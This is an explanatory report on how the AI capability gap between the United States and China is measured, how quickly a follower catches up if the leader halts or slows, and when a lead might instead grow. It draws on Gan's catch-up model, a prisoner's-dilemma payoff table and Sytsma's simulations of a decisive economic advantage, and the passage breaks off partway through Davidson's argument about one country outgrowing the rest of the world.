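# How the gap between two leading AI powers closes, and when they can negotiate instead of race

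## Leader, follower and the ways to measure the gap between them

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been ahead for years, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have narrowed the gap. *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap* (ABC News, 2026) reported that China was catching up fast even though American-led restrictions deny it the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States is the leader, meaning the country whose best system is more capable, and China is the follower, the country trying to catch up.

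Governments care about the gap because they expect the more capable country to gain military and economic power and to have more say in how the world regulates AI. They also care because a country needs a large lead to be confident that it can slow down to deal with a dangerous system and still be ahead afterwards.

China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race date from that plan. President Trump promised in Executive Order 14179 to "sustain and enhance" American dominance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a commercial stake in the race, argues that democracies must lead because authoritarian governments will otherwise shape the norms and use the best models for repression. Transformer, however, points to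 evidence that framing AI development as a race misrepresents China's priorities and hinders cooperation.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

A place in a ranking is a poor measure of distance. Moonshot's Kimi K3 stood third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, because American companies had released new models in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of two rival AI programmes, uses better measures and keeps them apart:

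- The **capability gap** is the difference between the leader's and the follower's capability at one date, on a stated scale.
- The **calendar lag** is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Some papers call it the raw lead.
- The **catch-up time** is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped now.

A common scale for measuring the gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining the results of many tests into a single number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

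To turn points into months, divide the gap by the leader's speed:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the leader gains in a year

If the leader's score on the index rises 15 points a year, a follower 5 points behind has a lag of four months. At 30 points a year, the same gap is two months. A faster leader can therefore shorten the lag in months even if the gap in points stays the same. The lag depends on how fast the leader gained the points that the follower still has to gain. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. A 5-point gap is a lag of a little over four months at the first rate and ten months at the second.

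Kimi K3, for example, scored 157.3 on its release on 16 July 2026, when the best American model, Claude Fable 5, stood at 162.5. At 14 points a year, that gap converts to 4.4 months. The release dates give the same lag, since the first American model to pass 157.3 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier on 5 March. The two figures match this closely partly by luck, because the leader's score rises in jumps. If Kimi K3 had scored 1.3 points higher, the matching American model would have been one from late April and the lag would have been 2.8 months. If it had scored 1.2 points lower, the lag would have been 5.3 months. Both changes are within Epoch AI's margin of error for the model, which is about 2.5 points either way. Neither country set a new record in the two weeks after the release, so the gap in points stayed the same while the lag in time grew by two weeks.

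Analysts also differ on when a follower has caught up. In its comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI counts a newer model as level with an older one unless the older one is significantly better, which gives an average lag of four months. If the newer model must score higher, the average lag is six months.

Changing the units of a scale changes the gap but not the lag. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Suppose the leader manages eight-hour tasks and the follower four-hour tasks. The gap is four hours, or one doubling on the logarithmic scale that Epoch AI uses for these data. If the leader reached four-hour tasks four months ago, the lag is four months on either scale.

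The measured lag also depends on which tests are used, and a lag quoted without its index could be off by a factor of two. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, 3.4 months behind. On Epoch's index, the first American model to reach GLM-5.2's score came out in November 2025, which makes the lag nearly seven months.

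Catch-up time is harder to measure, because nobody can observe it while the leader keeps moving. It also depends on how much of the follower's progress is its own. Take two followers with the same gap and the same lag, each 5 points behind the leader and gaining 15 points a year. The first does all its own work, while the second makes 5 of those points itself and gains the other 10 by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the first catches up in four months. The second takes longer, because it has less left to learn as it gets closer, and it would need a full year if the learning stopped at once. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes something similar about the United States and China. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and, as a matter of judgement, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United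 States halted.

Catch-up time can also change even if the gap stays the same. A follower with twice the computing power it had a year ago will close the same five-point gap sooner.

### Own research and diffusion

In Gan's model, the follower's speed is the sum of its own research and diffusion. Own research is the progress the follower makes with its own people, ideas and computing power, and it would continue even if the leader did not exist. Diffusion is the progress the follower makes by learning from, copying or using the leader's work. It closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is strongest when the follower is far behind and falls to zero when the two are level.

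The main physical input to each side's own research is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the many billions of numbers inside it, until the model does well on examples and tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Epoch AI puts it at about 66 trillion trillion operations for GPT-5, an estimate it labels speculative, and at 5.8 trillion trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Chinese model came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it, apparently using about an eleventh of the compute. We can't tell from these figures how much of that saving came from Moonshot's own ingenuity and how much from what it picked up from work done elsewhere.

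A country's total stock of chips is an imperfect measure of its research speed, because companies use much of their compute to serve customers and the total is split among several companies. In scenario material written before 2026, the AI Futures Project argued that the relevant measure is the compute concentrated in a single project. It put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent, and reasoned that China could catch up, or even take the lead, by pooling its chips better than the United States did.

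Returns to compute may also diminish. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a critique of the arms-race argument, puts the American advantage in computing infrastructure at roughly tenfold. On Gan's assumption, that would make American research a little over three times as fast, other things being equal, including the number and skill of the researchers and the AI models that now help to do the research.

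*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the tenfold figure, which is that leads in AI do not last. American firms also attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China, yet the gap in capability has been small. The paper attributes this mainly to cheaper, more efficient computation, and also to the spread of knowledge. The same numbers could also mean that the extra resources have kept the American lead from disappearing.

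For diffusion to happen, the follower needs something to learn from, access to it and the skill to use it. Sources include published papers and open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and outsiders can only send it requests and read the answers. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so analysts often use the gap between open and closed models as a proxy for the gap between the countries. This proxy is rough, because OpenAI has also released open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

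Even a closed model's answers can help another developer improve its own model. In distillation, a developer asks another, usually stronger, model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. ABC News reports that the American government accuses Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. Algorithms and model weights can also be stolen.

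Because of diffusion, the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. How much they would slow depends on the size of their own research effort, which outsiders know less well than their models' scores.

### The dilemma of restraint

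The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Each government would worry that it would stop and the other would not. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma if each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stopped than if both continued.

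Gan puts numbers on it. In each cell the leader's payoff comes first and the follower's second.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the follower pauses, the leader gets 2.5 by pausing and 3.2 by advancing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. The leader does better by advancing either way, and the follower faces the same choice. So both advance and receive 1.0 each, although each would have received 2.5 if both had paused.

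In the payoff calculation, each government values survival at 1 and sole strategic control at 4, and the two split control equally if they make the same choice. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each government therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

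Gan concedes that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and the other inputs are illustrative too. The dilemma depends only on the order of the four payoffs, but that order is also open to dispute. If a government believed that advancing alone carried the same 40 percent chance of catastrophe as a race, instead of 20 percent, advancing alone would be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than the 2.5 from a joint pause. If both governments believed this, neither would want to break a pause that it trusted the other to keep.

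The table also leaves out time, so it cannot show the gap. If the catch-up time is a year, the leader could stop for a few months, see whether the follower stopped too, and start again if it did not. The AI Futures Project relies on this when it argues that the United States could slow down alone for a while. A follower has no such margin, because it is already behind and falls further back every month it pauses alone.

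No single kind of evidence shows how large the gap is, how it closes and when the two powers can negotiate. Growth models show what follows from assumed speeds of research and diffusion, but those speeds must be estimated from other evidence. Tests of released models measure the gap in capability and the lag in time at a given date, but they miss what companies have not released. Studies of diffusion can trace the routes by which capability spreads and sometimes measure how much spreads by each. Game theory can identify the payoffs under which an agreement would hold, but not the payoffs governments actually have. The diplomatic record shows which agreements rivals have signed and kept, mostly on technologies other than AI.

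## How a follower catches up with a leader that stops or slows

When the leader stops, a follower that relies on diffusion needs longer than its lag to catch up, because it has less left to learn as it gets closer. Gan calculates how much longer.

The simplest version of the model gives the follower's speed in points of capability a month:

follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the follower's own research, G is the gap in points, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In this version a and δ are constant.

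### After a halt

Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks each month by exactly what the follower gains. If the gap was G₀ on the day of the halt, then t months later it is

G = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The catch-up time T is the number of months until this reaches zero:

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, measured on the day the leader halts. If u is 4, the follower gains four points by diffusion for every point it gains from its own research.

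The lag depends on the same quantities. If the follower was keeping pace, both countries were moving at a + δG₀ points a month, so the lag is G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves an expression in u alone:

T ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If a follower learns nothing from the leader, u is zero and the catch-up time equals the lag. The ratio rises with u and has no upper limit. The follower in the previous section is four months behind, makes 5 of its 15 points a year itself, and gets the other 10 from the leader. Its u is 2 and its ratio is 1.65, so it would need 6.6 months to catch up.

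Now take a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12. The ratio is 2, which requires a u of about 3.9, and δ is then ln(4.9) ÷ 12, or about 13 percent a month. If the leader gains 15 points a year, a six-month lag is a gap of 7.5 points. Before the halt the follower gains 1.25 points a month, of which 1.00 comes from diffusion and 0.25 from its own research. After the halt it slows down:

| Months after the halt | Gap left (points) | Share of the original gap | Follower's speed (points a month) |
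|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 100% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 59% | 0.84 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 31% | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 12% | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0 | 0% | 0.25 |

After six months, about 31 percent of the gap is left. Diffusion is then closing only 0.3 points a month, while the follower's own research still closes a quarter of a point. Closing the rest of the gap takes another six months, and in the last weeks nearly all the progress comes from the follower's own research.

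A follower with no research of its own would halve the gap every five months but never close it completely. A follower that stopped learning from the leader on the day of the halt would have to cover all 7.5 points through its own research, at a quarter of a point a month, which would take 30 months. The 12-month figure therefore depends on the follower continuing to learn from the leader's existing work long after the leader has stopped adding to it.

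### If the leader slows down

A leader that keeps moving at v points a month adds to the gap while the follower takes away from it. The gap then drifts towards a resting level at which the two balance:

resting gap = (v − a) ÷ δ

If v is at least as large as a, the resting gap is zero or more and the follower never overtakes. In the example, the leader can prevent overtaking by moving at only a quarter of a point a month, a fifth of its full speed. If v is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches its final goal first. A leader moving at 0.1 points a month would be overtaken after about 15 months, only three months later than if it had stopped.

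Staying ahead is a weak test, because the catch-up time can shrink a lot even if the follower never overtakes. If the leader in the example halves its speed to 0.625 points a month, the resting gap drops from 7.5 points to 2.8. After a year the actual gap is about 3.8 points, and the catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 8.2. It eventually settles at 6.8 months. At the resting gap, the formula for catch-up time simplifies to ln(v/a) ÷ δ, so each further halving of the leader's speed shortens the catch-up time by another 5.2 months, until v falls to a and the catch-up time is zero. A country that has moved slowly for a long time therefore can't stop for long without being caught.

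The follower slows down as well. In the example, its speed falls gradually from 1.25 points a month towards 0.625, the leader's new speed. mtslive's essay *America First* asks whether Chinese AI progress is tied so closely to American progress that the United States could slow both without a treaty. In Gan's model, a slower leader does slow the follower, but never below a minimum speed, *a*. One country could slow worldwide progress a great deal by itself if *a* is a fifth of the leader's full speed, as in the example, but only a little if *a* is four fifths.

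mtslive also points out that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work as much. Chinese companies would then have only older models to distil, and the American lead would survive. This would not help against a follower that can steal the internal work.

### Growing compute and AI that helps with research

Research speeds up over a year when companies keep buying chips and their models help to design the next models. Gan's full model therefore lets the speed of own research grow. Its capability scale runs from 0, the Automated Coder (an AI that automates machine learning engineering), to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

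Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Under Gan's diminishing returns, that doubles research capacity. Better models also speed up research, and the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The follower's own research grows for both reasons, while δ stays fixed.

Gan then solves for the starting speed of the follower's own research and the value of δ that together produce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. The result is a δ of 10.6 percent a month, with diffusion supplying 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. This δ is lower than the 13 percent in the simple example because the follower's own research more than doubles during the year and closes more of the gap. If that research stayed at its starting speed, the same δ would give a catch-up time of nearly 16 months. Most of the difference comes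 from compute, because the follower has to climb only about 6 percent of the scale to reach the halted leader, and the better models it gets on the way make its research just 14 percent faster.

In the full model, a leader needs little research to stay ahead. When the two countries are level, there is no gap to learn from, so the leader stays ahead as long as its research is faster than the follower's. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13.1 percent of the leader's full-speed pace. Because of diminishing returns, the leader can match that pace with 1.7 percent (13.1 percent squared) of its normal research compute. Research normally takes half of the leader's total compute, so the minimum is about 0.86 percent of the total. If the leader only has to stay ahead until it reaches the top of the scale, 0.85 percent is enough, and the follower catches up just as the leader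 finishes, in month 47. At 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes the leader after about 20 months.

If a leader spends only the minimum share of its compute on research, its catch-up time falls to nearly zero at some point. The lowest catch-up time is 2.9 months with 2.5 percent of compute on research, 4.5 months with 5 percent, and 9.9 months at full speed. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation would leave companies about 5 percent, because they would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. In Gan's model, such a rule keeps the United States ahead, but with less than half the margin it has at full speed. The timing of a slowdown also matters. Under a monthly ceiling on risk, which slows the leader mostly near the top of the scale, the catch-up time falls to 1.5 months.

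A leader that stops can fall behind and still finish first. Gan simulates a leader that stops for three years while the follower keeps racing. The follower passes it after 12 months, but the leader reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. This happens because the leader restarts with three years of extra compute, and the follower has nobody to learn from once it is in front.

The old leader might do even better than that, because the model leaves out what it can learn from the follower. mtslive notes that Chinese companies pioneered several techniques now central to American AI models. A government may still refuse to be behind for two years, however the race ends in the model.

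### Cutting own research or cutting diffusion

A leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. Chip restrictions mainly reduce the follower's own research, while better security and measures against distillation reduce diffusion.

In the simple model, cutting the follower's own research by 1 percent lengthens the catch-up time by 1 percent of the lag. Cutting δ by 1 percent lengthens it by 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

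That tie depends on the particular numbers used. If the lag is four months and the catch-up time is still 12, a 10 percent cut in diffusion adds 0.8 months and the same cut in the follower's own research adds 0.4. If the lag is eight months, the two figures swap. So a government that knows only that the lag is between four and eight months can't tell which cut has the larger effect.

In the full model Gan tries three larger interventions, starting from a catch-up time of 12 months:

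| Intervention | Catch-up time (months) | Added (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| Cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 | 2.9 |

Security looks more effective than chip controls here because its cut takes effect sooner. Halving diffusion takes full effect on the first day, whereas halving the growth of research capacity does not change the follower's research that day and leaves capacity 29 percent lower after a year than it would have been. Cutting the level of the follower's own research is a fairer comparison. That cut is half as deep as the cut in diffusion and adds about half as much time, so security and chip controls are again roughly equally effective for the size of the cut. Gan does not model what any of these measures would cost or whether a government could carry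 them out.

The table also takes the gap at the time of the halt as given. If the leader acts years before the halt, the gap has time to widen, and slowing diffusion then delays catch-up more than slowing the follower's own research. In the simple example, halving δ doubles the resting gap for a leader at full speed and eventually doubles the catch-up time to 24 months. Halving the follower's own research raises the catch-up time only to about 17 months. After δ is halved, the gap takes about ten months to get halfway to its new level.

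A fixed monthly share describes the spread of published methods better than it does theft. A thief who copies the weights of the leader's best model closes the gap in a day. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government, so China could obtain superhuman systems right after American companies built them. It concludes that slowing capability research while improving security as fast as possible might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. Gan's model cannot produce that result because δ does not depend on how fast the leader moves.

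### Where the inputs come from

Gan takes both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which published these estimates in August 2026 as part of a set of tentative proposals developed in about a week. The group set the catch-up time well above the lag because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. The group shows no calculation for either number.

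Gan's equations produce the 81 percent by turning the group's judgement back into a share, so the figure is not a measurement of diffusion. A reader who doubts the judgement has no reason to be persuaded by the percentage.

The share is also sensitive to the lag. Here are the results of the simple model for a 12-month catch-up time:

| Lag (months) | u | Gap closed by diffusion each month (δ) | Diffusion's share of progress |
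|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.8 | 24% | 94% |
| 6 | 3.9 | 13% | 80% |
| 8 | 1.4 | 7% | 58% |

The follower's own research makes up 6 percent of its progress in the top row and 42 percent in the bottom row. Keeping the lag at six months and varying the catch-up time from 9 to 18 months gives the same spread. The assumed speed of AI progress matters much less. When Gan doubles the leader's time to move along the scale, to 36 months, diffusion's share rises from 81 to 82 percent.

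A comparison with China's chips suggests that a year is too long an estimate and that eight or nine months is closer. Gan's calibrated follower does its own research at 13 percent of the leader's pace, equivalent under the square-root rule to having 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. The tenfold American advantage in computing infrastructure mentioned earlier would leave China with about 10 percent of the leader's compute, and so with 32 percent of the leader's research pace. Gan also calculates catch-up times for followers that have the same six-month lag but do more of their own research. A follower at 27 percent of the leader's pace needs 9.1 months, and one at 42 percent needs 7.6. The estimate for China could easily be wrong, because it assumes that China uses its chips for research as productively as the United States does and that the square-root rule holds.

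In an earlier scenario, the AI Futures Project arrived at a similar lag of three to six months, but put much more emphasis on China's own compute. It estimated that the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15 percent. It assumed that China would pool most of its share in one national project with 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American project would have 15 to 20 percent. With Gan's returns to compute, the Chinese project would run at 71 to 82 percent of the American pace. It would hardly need diffusion to keep up, and would catch up about six months after an American halt. The two scenarios have nearly the same lag, but their catch-up times differ by a factor of two.

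Other observers disagree about how much China learns from the leader. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter's review of Moonshot's model, judges that distillation from closed American models contributed at most a relatively small part of its quality. This counts against the highest diffusion shares but doesn't rule them out, because Moonshot could also have learned from published research and open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of using smuggled chips and stolen American advances to hold the lag to one or two years instead of four or five. Even if those figures are right, they don't show how much of the shorter lag is due to diffusion, because smuggled chips add to China's own research while stolen advances count as diffusion.

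### What would measure a and δ

How soon a follower would catch a leader that stops depends on how much of the follower's progress is its own, which can't be observed until the leader's speed changes. In the worked example, the follower keeps pace by gaining 1.25 points a month at a gap of 7.5 points. If it makes all 1.25 points itself, it would catch a halted leader in six months. If it makes only a quarter of a point itself, it would need 12 months, and if it makes none, it would never catch up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 therefore treats the time the follower still needs as a forecast, which depends on assumptions about compute, talent and the speedup from new AI.

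If the gap varied enough, one could plot the follower's monthly progress against it and get δ from the slope of the line and a from its height at a gap of zero. But at a δ of 13 percent, a gap 2 points wider adds only 0.8 points to the follower's progress over three months, which is well within Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K3 alone. The two countries also speed up together for reasons other than copying, such as better chips or a new idea that both learn about at around the same time.

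Sudden changes would be better evidence of how much Chinese progress depends on American models. If American companies cut off Chinese access to their models, or released nothing new for half a year, a dependent follower should slow down within months, while a self-reliant one should not. Fields where Chinese models already match or beat American ones are also useful evidence, because diffusion there should be close to zero and any progress comes from China's own research.

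The most direct evidence would come from inside the companies, where a developer could train the same model twice, once with data generated by American models and once without, and compare the results. mtslive proposes a related measure, the proportion of each foreign release that depends on the public capabilities of American models, but nobody publishes it. Even such evidence would miss some diffusion, since an engineer who has read about an American method can use it without leaving a trace in the training data.

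### If learning from the leader takes compute

In Gan's model, the diffusion parameter δ is the same for a follower with many chips as for one with few. In practice, diffusion takes compute, because distillation requires training runs and a company that borrows an algorithm has to run experiments to make it work.

Economists have studied a similar problem in how technology spreads between countries. In one type of model, every country that is behind gains on the leader. In the other, a country with too little capital absorbs the leader's technology so slowly that it falls further behind. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib 2003) compared the two using productivity growth from 1960 to 1995 and found that the data favoured the second. National productivity over 35 years is only loosely comparable to AI over 12 months, but the result is a reason to doubt that a follower always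 learns fast when it is far behind.

If compute limits learning, chip controls slow both the follower's own research and diffusion (δ). Halving both would leave u unchanged and double the catch-up time in the simple example from 12 months to 24. Gan's separate estimates for the two levers would then understate the effect of chip controls. But growing compute would also speed up diffusion. If δ and own research both doubled over a year, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about nine.

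The leader's extra time could also disappear. Suppose the follower has plenty to learn and lacks only the compute to learn it, so it absorbs one point a month however wide the gap is. Diffusion then does not fade until the two countries are almost level, so the follower keeps gaining 1.25 points a month and closes the 7.5-point gap in just over six months. A halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lag only if diffusion fades early, and no one has measured whether it does.

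A shortage of compute could also keep the follower behind the leader for a time. Epoch AI points out that if a new technique helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains a tenfold gap. Copying the leader's methods would then close only the part of the gap that comes from methods. If closing the rest took as much compute as the leader had used, a follower with a tenth of that compute would need about 20 months to catch up, assuming its compute doubled every six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with what appears to be a small fraction of the training compute, which suggests that a follower may need less compute than the leader used.

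## When a lead grows instead of shrinking

In Gan's model, a wide gap helps the follower because it has more to learn from the leader. A wide gap could also help the leader, because its better AI can speed up its research and earn money to pay for more chips. If these gains outweigh what the follower learns, the gap grows.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, asks when a lead would grow instead of shrinking. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The term echoes "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for a lead large enough to make world domination possible. Sytsma's term covers only growth and income, so a country could have a decisive economic advantage and still be unable or unwilling to coerce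 anyone.

### Three gaps that feed each other

Sytsma tracks three gaps between a leading and a following country. The technology gap (x) is the difference in how productive their AI and other methods are. The deployment gap (z) is the difference in how much AI adds to each country's workforce, and the hardware gap (h) is the difference in their capacity to run AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the countries are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

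Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = λx × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

change in z = λz × z + ρ × x − τ × (z − h, if z is larger)

change in h = λh × h + μ × y

Here y is the income gap, which is simply x + z if hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly to productivity. The Greek letters stand for the feedbacks:

| Symbol | What it does | Range in the simulations |
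|---|---|---|
| λx | Shrinks the technology gap through copying if negative; widens it if better AI helps to build still better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Shrinks the deployment gap as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Shrinks the hardware gap as the follower builds capacity | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Improves the leader's technology through experience of using it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Spreads better AI through the leader's economy | 0 to 1 |
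| τ | Slows deployment when the leader runs short of hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Turns higher income into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

### The test for a shrinking gap

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment is quick, so only technology and deployment matter. Both gaps shrink to zero if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0

λx × λz > β × ρ

The second condition compares how fast the gaps decay on their own with how strongly they feed each other. In the "scaling wall", one of several archetypes Sytsma uses to illustrate it, AI progress runs into limits and both gaps decay at 0.25 a year. The product of the decay rates is 0.0625, well above the product of the feedback strengths, 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the gaps shrink and eventually halve about every four years.

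In the "flywheel", both gaps decay at 0.2 a year, but each feedback is 0.9. The product of the feedbacks (0.81) exceeds the product of the decay rates (0.04), so the gaps grow, and each soon doubles every year. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. At that rate, a 10 percent lead becomes 21 percent after one year, 46 percent after two and 114 percent after three. This happens even though λx is negative, so a runaway lead does not require AI that improves itself.

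The flywheel can't keep up that pace, because its deployment gap grows much faster than its hardware gap. Once hardware runs short, the leader learns only from the AI it can actually run. Sytsma's appendix gives a different test for this case, with these main conditions:

λx + λh + μ < 0

λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ

The appendix also requires τ to exceed λz, which is always true in the simulations because λz is negative. Applying both tests to three of the archetypes gives the following results:

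| Archetype | If hardware is plentiful | If hardware is short |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 > 0.005: gaps shrink | 0.06 > 0.0005: gaps shrink |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 < 0.08: gaps grow | 0.015 > 0.01: gaps shrink, halving every 32 years |
| Flywheel | 0.04 < 0.81: gaps grow, doubling every year | 0.02 < 0.09: gaps grow, doubling every 4.5 years |

A hardware shortage slows the leader's feedback loop but doesn't stop it. The "stable gap" lasts only because the leader lacks hardware, and with plenty of it the leader would pull away.

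Sytsma assumes that one country leads on all three measures, but the United States could lead in technology while China leads in deployment. Sytsma's summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, suggests that China's capacity to deploy AI and build infrastructure could give it an advantage without the best models. In the flywheel, for example, a country that starts 0.1 ahead in technology and 0.2 behind in deployment, with plentiful hardware, loses its technology lead after about seven months and then falls further behind.

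### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these feedbacks, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above and ran the model 4,000 times. Each run covers 20 years, with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and investment that responds either quickly or slowly.

The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's in 2,024 runs, or 51 percent. The share ranged from 39 percent with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62 percent with a two-year head start and quick investment. The gap closed in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start was. A longer head start therefore makes divergence more extreme but hardly more common. In the remaining runs, the gap grew so slowly that the leader was on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years.

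| Driver | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology (λx above zero) | 1,942 | about 10 years |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | about 14.5 years, with the flywheel |
| Deployment flywheel | 2 | about 14.5 years, with reinvestment |

The fastest cases of self-reinforcing technology took about three years. Such self-reinforcement is rare because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage, after which reinvestment becomes the main driver.

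The 51 percent depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so it is not the probability that AI will produce such a gap. Five eighths of that range is above zero, and every run with a positive λx fails both tests, so most runs diverge. Separating the two kinds of run is more useful. Roughly 78 percent of those with self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a one in ten chance would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent.

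The top of the λx range is also questionable. Sytsma starts from the estimate that software progress is equivalent to doubling compute every six months, or 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automated research makes progress four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. Half of the progress counts towards the technology gap, and a quarter of the speedup survives diffusion. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. This is how far the leader would pull ahead each year, in logarithms. But the model multiplies it by the gap, which gives the same speed only if the gap is 1. At a gap of 4, the leader pulls ahead four times as fast as the estimate implies.

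A steady 0.5 a year would still produce a hundredfold lead in technology after about nine years, but only if the follower did not automate its own research in that time.

### Responding early or late

Sytsma also tests what the follower can do about a growing gap. The test repeats each run that reached a hundredfold gap, but now the follower responds once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research, its hardware growth and its learning from use. "Ecosystem containment" limits the spread of the leader's AI, including in other countries. The table gives the share of runs in which the response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

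| Response at a fivefold gap | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if technology was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it was not.

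Waiting does the most harm when technology reinforces itself. Strong denial prevents the hundredfold gap in about 25 percent of those runs if the follower acts early, and in about half as many if it waits until the gap is fivefold. Sytsma concludes that an early, weak response works better than a late, strong one. That is too general, because without self-reinforcing technology, a moderate delay makes strong denial only slightly less effective, and the strength of denial matters a great deal at a fivefold gap.

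The poor results against self-reinforcing technology also depend on how mild the response is. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while positive values run up to 0.5, so it turns λx negative in 12 percent of the positive range. A harsher response might do better, but the follower would need the power to carry it out. Sytsma's examples of denial include tight controls on advanced chips, which the leader now imposes on the follower.

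### Can one country outgrow the rest?

The self-reinforcing case depends on AI that does research. Tom Davidson extends the argument to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. If AI could do all work, a country could spend its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as it grew. Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

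Y = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

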